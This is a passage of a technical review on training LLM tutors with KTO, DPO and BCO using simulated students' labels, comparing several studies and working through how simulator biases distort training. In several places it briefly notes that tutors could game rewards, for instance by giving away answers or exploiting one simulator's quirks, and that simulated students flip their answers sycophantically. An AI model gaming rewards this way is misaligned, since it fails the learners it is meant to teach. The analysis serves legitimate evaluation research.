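Synthetic labels also depend on what their makers count as good teaching. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, had GPT-4o write 26,621 conversations between students and tutors. They labeled the tutor's first reply as preferred and a later one as rejected because the first usually answers the question more directly, though in the biology data directness can count against a reply. Given answers from four training methods, 107 volunteers chose those from the new method, COALA, 39% of the time and those from DPO 29% of the time. This test measured which answers people liked but not what they learned.

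### Predicting the student's next answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) based their preference data on what a student would do next. They used MathDial, a collection of tutoring conversations about school mathematics problems. Each conversation starts from a student's wrong solution, which the tutor tries to help the student correct.

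For each tutor turn, the researchers gathered four candidates: the human tutor's own words and replies from GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models. A student model called LLMKT read the conversation and predicted the probability $y$ that the student's next response would be correct. GPT-4o gave the candidate an overall score from 1 to 10 against a teaching rubric, which covered points such as identifying the error, giving a useful hint and withholding the final answer. With $r$ as that score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the candidate's total was

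$$s = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the predicted answer and is unrelated to loss aversion. Two candidates formed a ranked pair if their totals differed by more than 0.1. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's replies, then trained it with DPO on about 9,700 pairs.

The prediction can separate replies that the rubric scores equally, as one of the paper's examples shows. Chloe buys strawberries at \$50 a dozen and sells them at \$30 per half dozen, and a student has confused her revenue with her profit. GPT-4o's reply worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked only for \$50 divided by 2. Both replies scored 10 on the rubric, but LLMKT predicted a 59% chance that the student would answer the first correctly and an 84% chance for the second. If both had been candidates in training,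 the rubric alone would have produced a tie and no pair. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their total scores differ by 0.125, which is enough to form a pair that favours the trained tutor's reply.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama, then trained with DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

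Raising $\lambda$ generally increased the predicted chance of a correct answer and lowered the rubric score. However, going from 0.75 to 1 did not raise the prediction further, and removing the prediction altogether also lowered the rubric score. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest values between 0.5 and 0.75.

The rise from 0.49 to 0.65 is hard to interpret because LLMKT was used both to choose the training pairs and to grade the result. The tutor may have learned to break problems into manageable steps, which is good teaching, or to ask for easier arithmetic, which is not necessarily good teaching. The researchers saw some of both, though they judged that most of the tasks went beyond simple arithmetic. LLMKT's predictions are also about simulated students rather than real children, since GPT-3.5 played the students in MathDial and crowdworkers played the tutors.

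Two university students compared the tutors on 50 turns. They ranked the DPO tutor's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer, with an average rank of 1.75 against 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for the human tutors. But the two students' rankings barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.06. No real learners took lessons from the tutor, which the researchers call the most significant limitation of their work.

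### Comments scored by simulated revisions

In writing, a better revision can take the place of a correct answer. In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to comment on essays from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. They had 363 essays, each with comments from three classmates and the author's revised version, and set 72 aside for testing.

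From the remaining essays they trained two simulated students, one based on Llama-3 8B and one on GPT-3.5, to revise an essay in response to comments. A separate Llama-3 8B model learned to write comments by imitating the classmates. The method, PROF, then improved this second model in rounds:

1. The model writes several sets of comments on an essay.
2. The Llama-based student revises the essay once for each set.
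3. GPT-4 scores the revisions with the course's grading rubric.
4. The comments behind the best and worst revisions become a ranked pair.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the reference model.

The researchers tested mainly on the GPT-3.5 student, partly because a model can learn to exploit the quirks of one simulator, and a test on the same simulator would not reveal this. The test was only partly independent of training, because both simulators had learned from the same students and the same rubric prompt scored the essays in training and testing.

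The table shows the best-performing setup. The last column gives GPT-4's rating of the comments themselves, for qualities such as encouraging students to find improvements on their own.

| Source of comments | Score of simulated revisions | Rating of comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, shown examples | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, imitating classmates | 79.4 | 63.1 |
| After round 1 of PROF | 80.0 | 70.6 |
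| After round 2 | 77.5 | 71.6 |
| After round 3 | 79.4 | 72.4 |

Training the tutor on a simulated student's revisions hardly improved the revisions that student went on to make. The researchers ran three rounds of training with the simulated student set to each of three levels of randomness. Only two of the nine resulting models beat simple imitation, by at most 0.6 points, and neither came from the third round.

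The comments themselves changed more, with less praise and generally more problems pointed out and solutions offered. GPT-4 rated them much higher for teaching quality, although the training had not targeted that rating. The higher ratings are not evidence of better revisions, since imitating classmates produced the lowest-rated comments in the table but led to better revisions than GPT-4's own comments did. This may be because explicit corrections are easy to follow and leave the student less to work out.

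Real students wrote the essays and revisions that trained the simulators, but none of them received the model's comments. If a trial gave students those comments and their essays improved, it would show only that students can improve an essay with the comments in front of them. To test whether students had learned, the trial would also need to have them write a new essay without help.

### A teacher whose student really is a model

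Sometimes the learner is the model that the developer wants to train. *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ARTE, a method in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote training examples for Gemma-2B, a model small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

The teacher first drafted 250 questions for each of 23 reasoning tasks, with four worked solutions to each question. To score a solution, the researchers put it and its question into the student's prompt as an example and counted how many of 40 other questions the student then answered correctly. They paired the best solution to each question with the worst, and paired high- and low-scoring questions in a similar way. They then trained the teacher on both kinds of pair with DPO. The trained teacher wrote new examples, and the researchers fine-tuned the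 student on them.

With no examples in its prompt, the student then answered 42.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.6% when it trained on the original teacher's questions and the best-scoring of their draft solutions. With three examples in the prompt, the figures were 43.4% and 40.0%. Most of the improvement came from better questions, not better solutions. The trained teacher also wrote useful examples for other models of about the same size.

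This method comes closest to meeting the aim of teaching, since the researchers trained the actual learner and then tested it on new questions. It works because a quick trial with one example predicts reasonably well how fine-tuning will affect the same model. It gives no evidence that a human student would benefit from the same questions.

### Reinforcement learning with a chess student

The most direct comparison of two simulated learners is *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chess. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to simulate a player, using the moves of real players on the website Lichess and examples of how a player should correct a mistake after advice. It then used this simulator to train a tutor with GRPO.

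Each training episode starts with a chess position and a bad move that a real player made in it. The tutor explains what went wrong, and the simulated student chooses a new move. The reward is how much better the new move is, as measured by the chess program Stockfish. A developer could convert this number into a binary label for KTO by marking every explanation that led to a better move as good. Like any reward based on the student's next answer, this one has a weakness, since a tutor could earn it by naming the best move.

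For comparison, the researchers trained a second tutor with GPT-5.4 playing the student. A third tutor received only the supervised fine-tuning that all three started with. Eight competitive chess players then rated the explanations without knowing which tutor wrote them, producing 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
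| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained simulator as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with the fitted simulator came first on every measure. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which they say the comparison isolates because all three tutors shared the same starting point and training setup. But the two rewards differed in more than the simulated student. Unlike the GPT-5.4 reward, the fitted simulator's reward also included two small classifiers, one that checked whether an explanation followed the intended teaching style and one that penalised false descriptions of the board. The researchers argue that these classifiers are part of the simulator because they use its internal activations, which GPT-5.4's interface does not expose.

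This is a fair argument for using an open model, but the value of an accurate simulated student remains unclear. The two largest gains, in accuracy and in fit to a student who prefers guiding questions, are the gains one would expect from the classifiers. Quality of guidance, which depends less directly on the classifiers, rose by only 0.23 points over the GPT-5.4 version. A better test would be to train a tutor on the fitted simulator's moves alone, or to give the GPT-5.4 version separate checks for style and accuracy.

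The GPT-5.4 tutor's shortfall in accuracy is also too small to show that its training did harm. The tutor was free of misleading errors in 53 of 74 judgments, compared with 56 for the tutor with no reinforcement learning. The raters did not take part as learners, and the study did not test whether anyone's chess improved.

### Rewards over a whole lesson

Other groups reward a whole conversation instead of a single explanation. According to Adak and colleagues, David Dinucu-Jianu and co-workers trained tutors this way with simulated students in 2025 and found that rewarding solved problems made the tutor give away more solutions, while demanding stricter teaching led students to solve fewer problems in the short term. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor to teach through questions, using a simulated student whose behaviour the developer can control.

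*The Assistance Dilemma* uses the simulated learner's gain as the reward and applies the same training method to models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. On MathDial, the largest of these tutors ranked first among all the tutors tested, both in its score from a reward model for teaching and in its win rate over human teachers. Both results are judgments of the teaching, not students' test results. The learner was a single frozen language model, so a tutor could become good at correcting that model's particular mistakes. The training also did not reward encouraging the student or building rapport, because neither affected the simulated learner's score.

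### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained a tutor with KTO or BCO on labels from simulated learners and compared it with one trained on labels from real learners. The biology experiments come closest, but their labels came from GPT-4's choices as a tutor, and they had no human labels for comparison. It is therefore unknown whether KTO would perform the same relative to DPO with simulated learners as with real ones.

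A direct test would need at least four tutors trained from the same starting model, one for each combination of method (KTO or DPO) and source of labels (simulated or real learners). Real students would then use the tutors and later take a test without help. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two tutors, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 390 students per tutor, or nearly 1,600 for all four. Detecting whether the gap between KTO and DPO changes by that much depending on the source of the labels would take twice as many.

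Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial from 2026 in which Angel Chung and co-workers combined a language-model tutor with reinforcement learning. Students whose practice problems adapted to their progress did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. The researchers used reinforcement learning to choose the order of the problems, not the tutor's words, so the trial did not test a tutor trained on simulated responses.

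## What errors in simulated learners do to the trained model

Nobody appears to have trained the same tutor once on simulated learners' labels and once on real learners' labels, so the best available evidence comes from comparing the labels themselves. Several studies from 2026 compare simulated learners' ratings and answers with those of real students. The kind of error they found matters as much as its size, because a training loss can be robust to some kinds and not others.

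### Simulated ratings and students' ratings

*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 321 first-year students at a Japanese high school that receives government support for science teaching. The students answered seven multiple-choice biology questions and read feedback that a language model had written on their answers in six styles, including comprehensive, step-by-step and encouraging. They rated the feedback from 1 to 3 on six criteria, such as how easy it was to understand, giving 4,478 evaluations.

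Six language models then rated the same feedback. To compare the models with the students as a group, the researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of style and criterion, which gave 36 averages per model. The table compares each model's averages with the students' by order (rank correlation) and level (average error, in points on the three-point scale). For the last two columns, the prompt also described the personality of a randomly chosen student.

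| Model | Rank correlation | Average error | Rank correlation, with personality | Average error, with personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

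The correlations are imprecise, since one of 0.64 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.8 if the 36 averages were independent. Personality descriptions brought every model's ratings closer to the students' level but had no consistent effect on the order. Without these descriptions, the smallest model had the lowest error but almost no correlation, because it gave middling scores to nearly everything. A simulator can therefore match students' average rating and still be useless for telling good feedback from bad.

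Predicting one student's ratings was harder. Without examples, the correlation between simulated and real ratings stayed around 0.1 for many models. Adding six of the student's other ratings to the prompt raised the correlation for every model, to at most 0.479. Students may rate inconsistently, in which case even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1.

Most of the large errors were ratings that were too high. GPT-5's rating was at least a point above the students' average in 65 cases, and never a point or more below it. Comprehensive feedback accounted for 29 of the 65, and all six models overrated it more often than any other style. The models also gave higher ratings to feedback with arrows and other symbols. Some justified high scores with invented evidence, such as agreement with a teacher's explanation that was not part of the task.

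### Simulated students who recover too easily

When a simulated learner's next answer is used as the label, the learner has to stay wrong until a hint addresses the mistake. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether seven models do this. Each model played a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception on the same topic, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong.

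The researchers' selective flip score is the rate of corrected answers after targeted feedback minus the average rate after the other two. A score near zero means that the content of the feedback made little difference. These are results for four of the models on arithmetic problems:

| Simulated student | Corrected after targeted feedback | After misaligned feedback | After generic feedback | Selective flip score |
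|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Models that could solve the problems unaided were the least selective about which corrections changed their answers. The prompt gave the wrong answer without naming the misconception, but this does not fully explain the result. In another test, the models first explained their wrong answers, and several of the stronger ones described the right misconception coherently but still dropped it after any kind of correction.

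Fine-tuning repaired much of this. Do and colleagues trained two small models on synthetic replies in which the student corrected a mistake only after targeted feedback. Qwen3 4B's score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on questions from the learning platform Eedi, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 0.45 and 0.09. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the score raised the scores further in most cases, and much of the improvement carried over from one dataset to the other. However, the researchers chose the target behaviour themselves and did not measure it in students. A real student who has made a careless slip may well correct it after hearing only "try again".

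*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated student replies with real ones. Models predicted each student reply in about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school mathematics students, given the conversation so far. A prompted GPT-4.1 took the same kind of action as the student, such as answering or asking for information, 50% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on other conversations and then trained with DPO, did so 68% of the time.

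The two models rarely reproduced students' mistakes. When the real student was wrong, GPT-4.1 made the same error 2% of the time and the Llama model 5%. Giving GPT-4.1 a summary of the whole conversation, which revealed some of the errors, raised its rate only to 19%. The prompted models also answered correctly too often and wrote too much. With an example conversation in the prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 words per reply, compared with 4.1 for students and 2.3 for the Llama model. Nobody can predict every reply, so the highest achievable scores are unknown. But a tutor trained on these simulated students would rarely encounter the mistakes real students make.

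The same pattern appears in programming. In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026) had models continue real students' attempts at introductory Python assignments. They measured coverage, the share of a student's later submissions for which the simulated student was still working on the task. GPT-5-mini's coverage was only 34%, because it usually solved the assignment while the real student was still debugging. Qwen3 4B's coverage rose from 53% to 92% after fine-tuning on students' logs, and to 98% after DPO training that preferred a student's next submission to a later one with a different grade. Nearly all the students in the test data eventually got full marks, so the study provides little evidence about those who give up. Koutcheme and colleagues did not test whether the better simulators train better tutors.

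Researchers also disagree about what a good simulated learner should do after a hint. Yang and colleagues, whose StudentSim trained the chess tutor described earlier, score a simulator's responsiveness by how often it reaches the correct answer after guidance. In mathematics, their simulators scored 92%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. A simulated student that recovered after every hint would score 100% on this measure and zero on the selective flip score. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterward, so the records do not show how the real students would have responded to it.

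Their other measure, fidelity, does use real behaviour, since it compares a simulator's first response with the student's. Training raised it from GPT-5.4's 23% of moves to 51% in chess, but only from 61% to 64% in mathematics.

### Following the errors through the losses

None of these studies follows the errors into a loss for good-or-bad labels, but the approval threshold makes the calculation short. The examples below use invented approval rates unless they name a source. Let $q$ be an answer's approval rate in the training data and $t$ the approval threshold. At a given point on KTO's curve, the average push on the answer is proportional to

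$$(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)\,(q-t)$$

An error in the simulated learner changes $q$, and its effect depends on what happens to the distance between $q$ and $t$.

#### Random flips

When good and bad labels have equal weight, random flips weaken KTO's push on an answer but do not change its direction, as the discussion of AlpacaFarm showed. If 10% of labels flip, an answer with 80% approval appears to have 74%. KTO still makes that answer more likely, but the push is a fifth weaker.

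An optimiser such as AdamW may restore much of the lost step size, but not the lost information. A developer would need nearly twice as many labels to establish with the same confidence that this answer's approval rate is above 50%. The number of labels needed rises steeply with the error rate. For answers close to 50% approval, randomly flipping 45% of labels would produce a correlation of 0.1 between simulated and real labels, and the developer would need about 100 times as many labels. At the best individual correlation in the biology study, 0.479, the developer would need about four times as many.

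With label errors, BCO and DPO still rank good answers above bad ones, but by a smaller margin, because both methods fit the approval or preference rate itself. At $\beta = 0.1$, BCO would normally settle 46 nats above its reference level for an answer with 99% approval, but with 10% of labels flipped, it settles at 21. If 80% of learners prefer one explanation to another, the same flip rate reduces DPO's optimal gap between them from 13.9 to 10.5 nats.

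#### A simulator that is too generous to everything

Suppose the simulated learner approves of every explanation 20 percentage points more often than students do. The developer tuned KTO's weights on students' labels, half of which were good, so the threshold is 50%. The last three columns show how far each explanation is from the threshold, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Approval by students | Approval by simulator | Students' labels, threshold 50% | Simulated labels, threshold 50% | Simulated labels, threshold 70% |
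|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| B | 45% | 65% | −5 | +15 | −5 |
| C | 55% | 75% | +5 | +25 | +5 |
| D | 70% | 90% | +20 | +40 | +20 |

With the old weights, KTO makes B more probable even though most students reject it, and no longer makes A less probable. If the developer recomputes the weights from the simulator's labels, 70% of which are good, the threshold rises to 70% and the responses return to their original distances from it.

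BCO's matching, which Jung and colleagues designed to correct for unequal mixes of prompts, estimates its weights from the same labels it trains on, so it adjusts automatically. At $\beta = 0.1$, the four explanations settle at −8.5, −2.0, +2.0 and +8.5 nats relative to the reference level with students' labels, and at −8.5, −2.3, +2.5 and +13.5 with the simulator's.

The correction is exact for KTO only if the shift is the same number of percentage points for every answer. Generosity may instead add a constant to the log-odds of approval, which moves middling answers further than popular ones. For example, suppose four explanations have approval rates of 20%, 48%, 62% and 70%, which average 50%. Adding 2 to the log-odds changes the rates to 65%, 87%, 92% and 95%, which average 85%. The second explanation moves from just below the average to just above it, so training would raise its probability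 even with recomputed weights. Such errors first affect answers near the average, where a mistake does the least harm.

#### Generosity that depends on the question

In the biology study, the larger models were more generous when the student had answered correctly. GPT-5's average error was 0.47 points for feedback on correct answers and 0.39 on incorrect ones. The tutor's prompt includes the student's answer, so this error affects all feedback on the same prompt alike but varies between prompts.

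To exaggerate the effect, suppose the simulator adds 1.5 to the log-odds of approval after a correct answer and nothing after an incorrect one. Each student receives one of two comments, and the four combinations of answer and comment are equally common. With balanced weights, KTO's threshold is 65%.

| Student's answer | Comment | Approval by students | Approval by simulator | Effect of KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
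| Correct | Better | 60% | 87% | raises it |
| Correct | Worse | 40% | 75% | raises it |
| Incorrect | Better | 60% | 60% | lowers it |
| Incorrect | Worse | 40% | 40% | lowers it |

The model trained with KTO has learned the simulator's bias toward certain students. Training raises the probability of a comment that most students reject and lowers the probability of one that most students like.

A pairwise loss avoids this. Suppose the simulated learner labels both comments on the same prompt independently, and the developer keeps the pairs in which one is good and the other bad. The log-odds that the better comment wins are

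$$\log\frac{q_A(1-q_B)}{(1-q_A)\,q_B} = \log\frac{q_A}{1-q_A} - \log\frac{q_B}{1-q_B}$$

Adding the same constant to both terms on the right changes nothing. DPO's best gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is 8.1 nats in favour of the better comment, whether or not the student's answer was correct.

The cancellation leaves fewer usable pairs, because a generous simulator calls both comments good more often. After a correct answer, only 32% of pairs would contain one good and one bad label, compared with 52% for real students. Asking the simulated learner to compare the comments directly avoids this loss, provided it doesn't just pick whichever comes first. The cancellation also requires the same simulated learner to judge both comments. If a strict persona rates one and a lenient persona rates the other, the difference between the personas affects the labels.

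BCO with matching achieves nearly the same result without pairs. It estimates separate averages for the two kinds of prompt, and the comments end up within about half a nat of where they would be with students' labels. A developer using KTO could similarly set separate weights for feedback on correct and incorrect answers.

#### Generosity tied to a feature of the answer

Overrating comprehensive feedback is more serious because the error differs between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose 60% of real students approve of a short comment and 45% approve of a comprehensive one. Simulated students approve of the short comment at the same 60% rate, but approve of the comprehensive one 75% of the time.

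| Loss ($\beta = 0.1$) | With students' labels | With simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights | Raises short, lowers exhaustive | Raises both, exhaustive faster |
| KTO, balanced weights | Raises short, lowers exhaustive | Lowers short, raises exhaustive |
| BCO | Short ends 6.1 nats higher | Exhaustive ends 6.9 nats higher |
| DPO | Short ends 6.1 nats higher | Exhaustive ends 6.9 nats higher |

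All of the losses now favour the comment that students like less. Balancing KTO's weights, which corrected the error when simulated students were uniformly too generous, makes the result worse here because the exhaustive comments raise the average approval rate to 67.5%, above that of the accurately rated short comment. More simulated labels would only make the wrong result more certain.

A developer who tracks only simulated approval during training can also miss the error, because that approval steadily improves. If exhaustive comments grow from half of the tutor's output to 90%, approval by the simulator rises from 67.5% to 73.5%, while approval by students falls from 52.5% to 46.5%.

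#### A learner who recovers after any hint

A simulator that drops its misconception whatever the feedback causes too many hints to be labeled good and reduces the difference in success rates between good and bad hints. Suppose real students correct their answers 60% of the time after targeted feedback, 30% after misaligned feedback and 20% after generic feedback. For GPT-OSS 120B, the measured rates were 96%, 94% and 93%. If a hint counts as good whenever the next answer is correct, KTO with equal weights would make all three kinds of hint more likely, when it should make only targeted hints more likely.

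Recomputing the weights restores the right directions, since only targeted hints are above the simulator's average. But they are less than 2 points above it, compared with 23 points for the students. Training on pairs does not solve this problem either, because only about 10% of pairs of a targeted and a generic hint would contain one success and one failure, compared with 56% for the students.

With so little contrast, other influences on the label can take over. The MathDial tutors described earlier trained on pairs whose total scores differed by more than 0.1, with half of the total coming from the predicted chance of a correct next answer. A 3-point difference in that chance adds only 0.015 to the gap. In practice, the teaching rubric would decide nearly every pair, and the simulated learner would add cost but almost no information. (Those tutors used a student model fitted to dialogue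 data, which may separate hints better than a prompted model does.)

### Checks before and after training

These cases suggest starting with a small sample of real learners. The students and the simulator label the same answers, and the developer compares their approval rates by length, symbols, praise, step-by-step instructions and whether the student had answered correctly. An overall agreement rate would miss the problem. In the biology study, for example, the smallest model had a low average error even though its ordering was nearly random.

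A small sample of student labels can reveal a large error in the simulator. In the example of short and exhaustive comments, students favour the short one by 15 points and the simulator favours the exhaustive one by 15, a discrepancy of 30 points. If the simulator's rates are known precisely, about 43 student labels on each kind of comment would be enough to detect this with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a discrepancy of 10 points would take about 380 labels on each kind. These figures assume that each label comes from a different student. The comparison can only find biases in features that somebody thought to record.

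The remedy depends on the pattern of discrepancies. If the simulator overrates every answer by the same amount, adjusting the weights is enough. If the error varies with the prompt, ranked pairs or BCO's matching will remove most of it. If it varies with the answer, the simulator itself has to be improved, for example by fine-tuning it on real ratings, though Furuhashi and colleagues leave that to future research. A cruder option is to pair only comments of similar length, which keeps the simulator's length bias out of the labels but teaches the tutor nothing about how long a comment should be.

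The weighting rule of Ethayarajh and colleagues depends on the numbers of good and bad labels, so a developer who switches to simulated labels has to count them again, and has to repeat the count each round if the tutor generates new answers during training. But weighting by these counts sets the threshold at the simulator's average approval rate, which is a low bar if most of the answers are poor. The human sample allows a better choice. If the simulator approves 70% of the time of comments that half of students approve of, setting $\lambda_U/\lambda_D = 0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3, puts the threshold at 70% simulated approval whatever the mix of answers.

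Testing the trained tutor with a different simulator, as in the essay study, can reveal shortcuts that exploit the first one. It is less likely to reveal shortcuts that exploit a bias both simulators share. The six models that overrated comprehensive feedback came from three developers, so a tutor that had learned to write too much could pass a test with any of them. Adak and colleagues list other problems that make a tutor look better than it is, such as simulated students who only pretend to be confused and judges that share the simulator's biases.

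Only tests with real learners can settle whether such a tutor helps. The most informative small trial would randomly assign students who have made the same mistake to targeted, misaligned or generic feedback, then compare their correction rates with the simulator's. This would show how selectively real students respond to feedback, which can't be determined from the selective flip score or StudentSim's measure of responsiveness. A tutor that does well in this trial would still need the later, unassisted test described in the previous section, because a simulator can predict a student's next answer correctly and still be wrong about what the student remembers.
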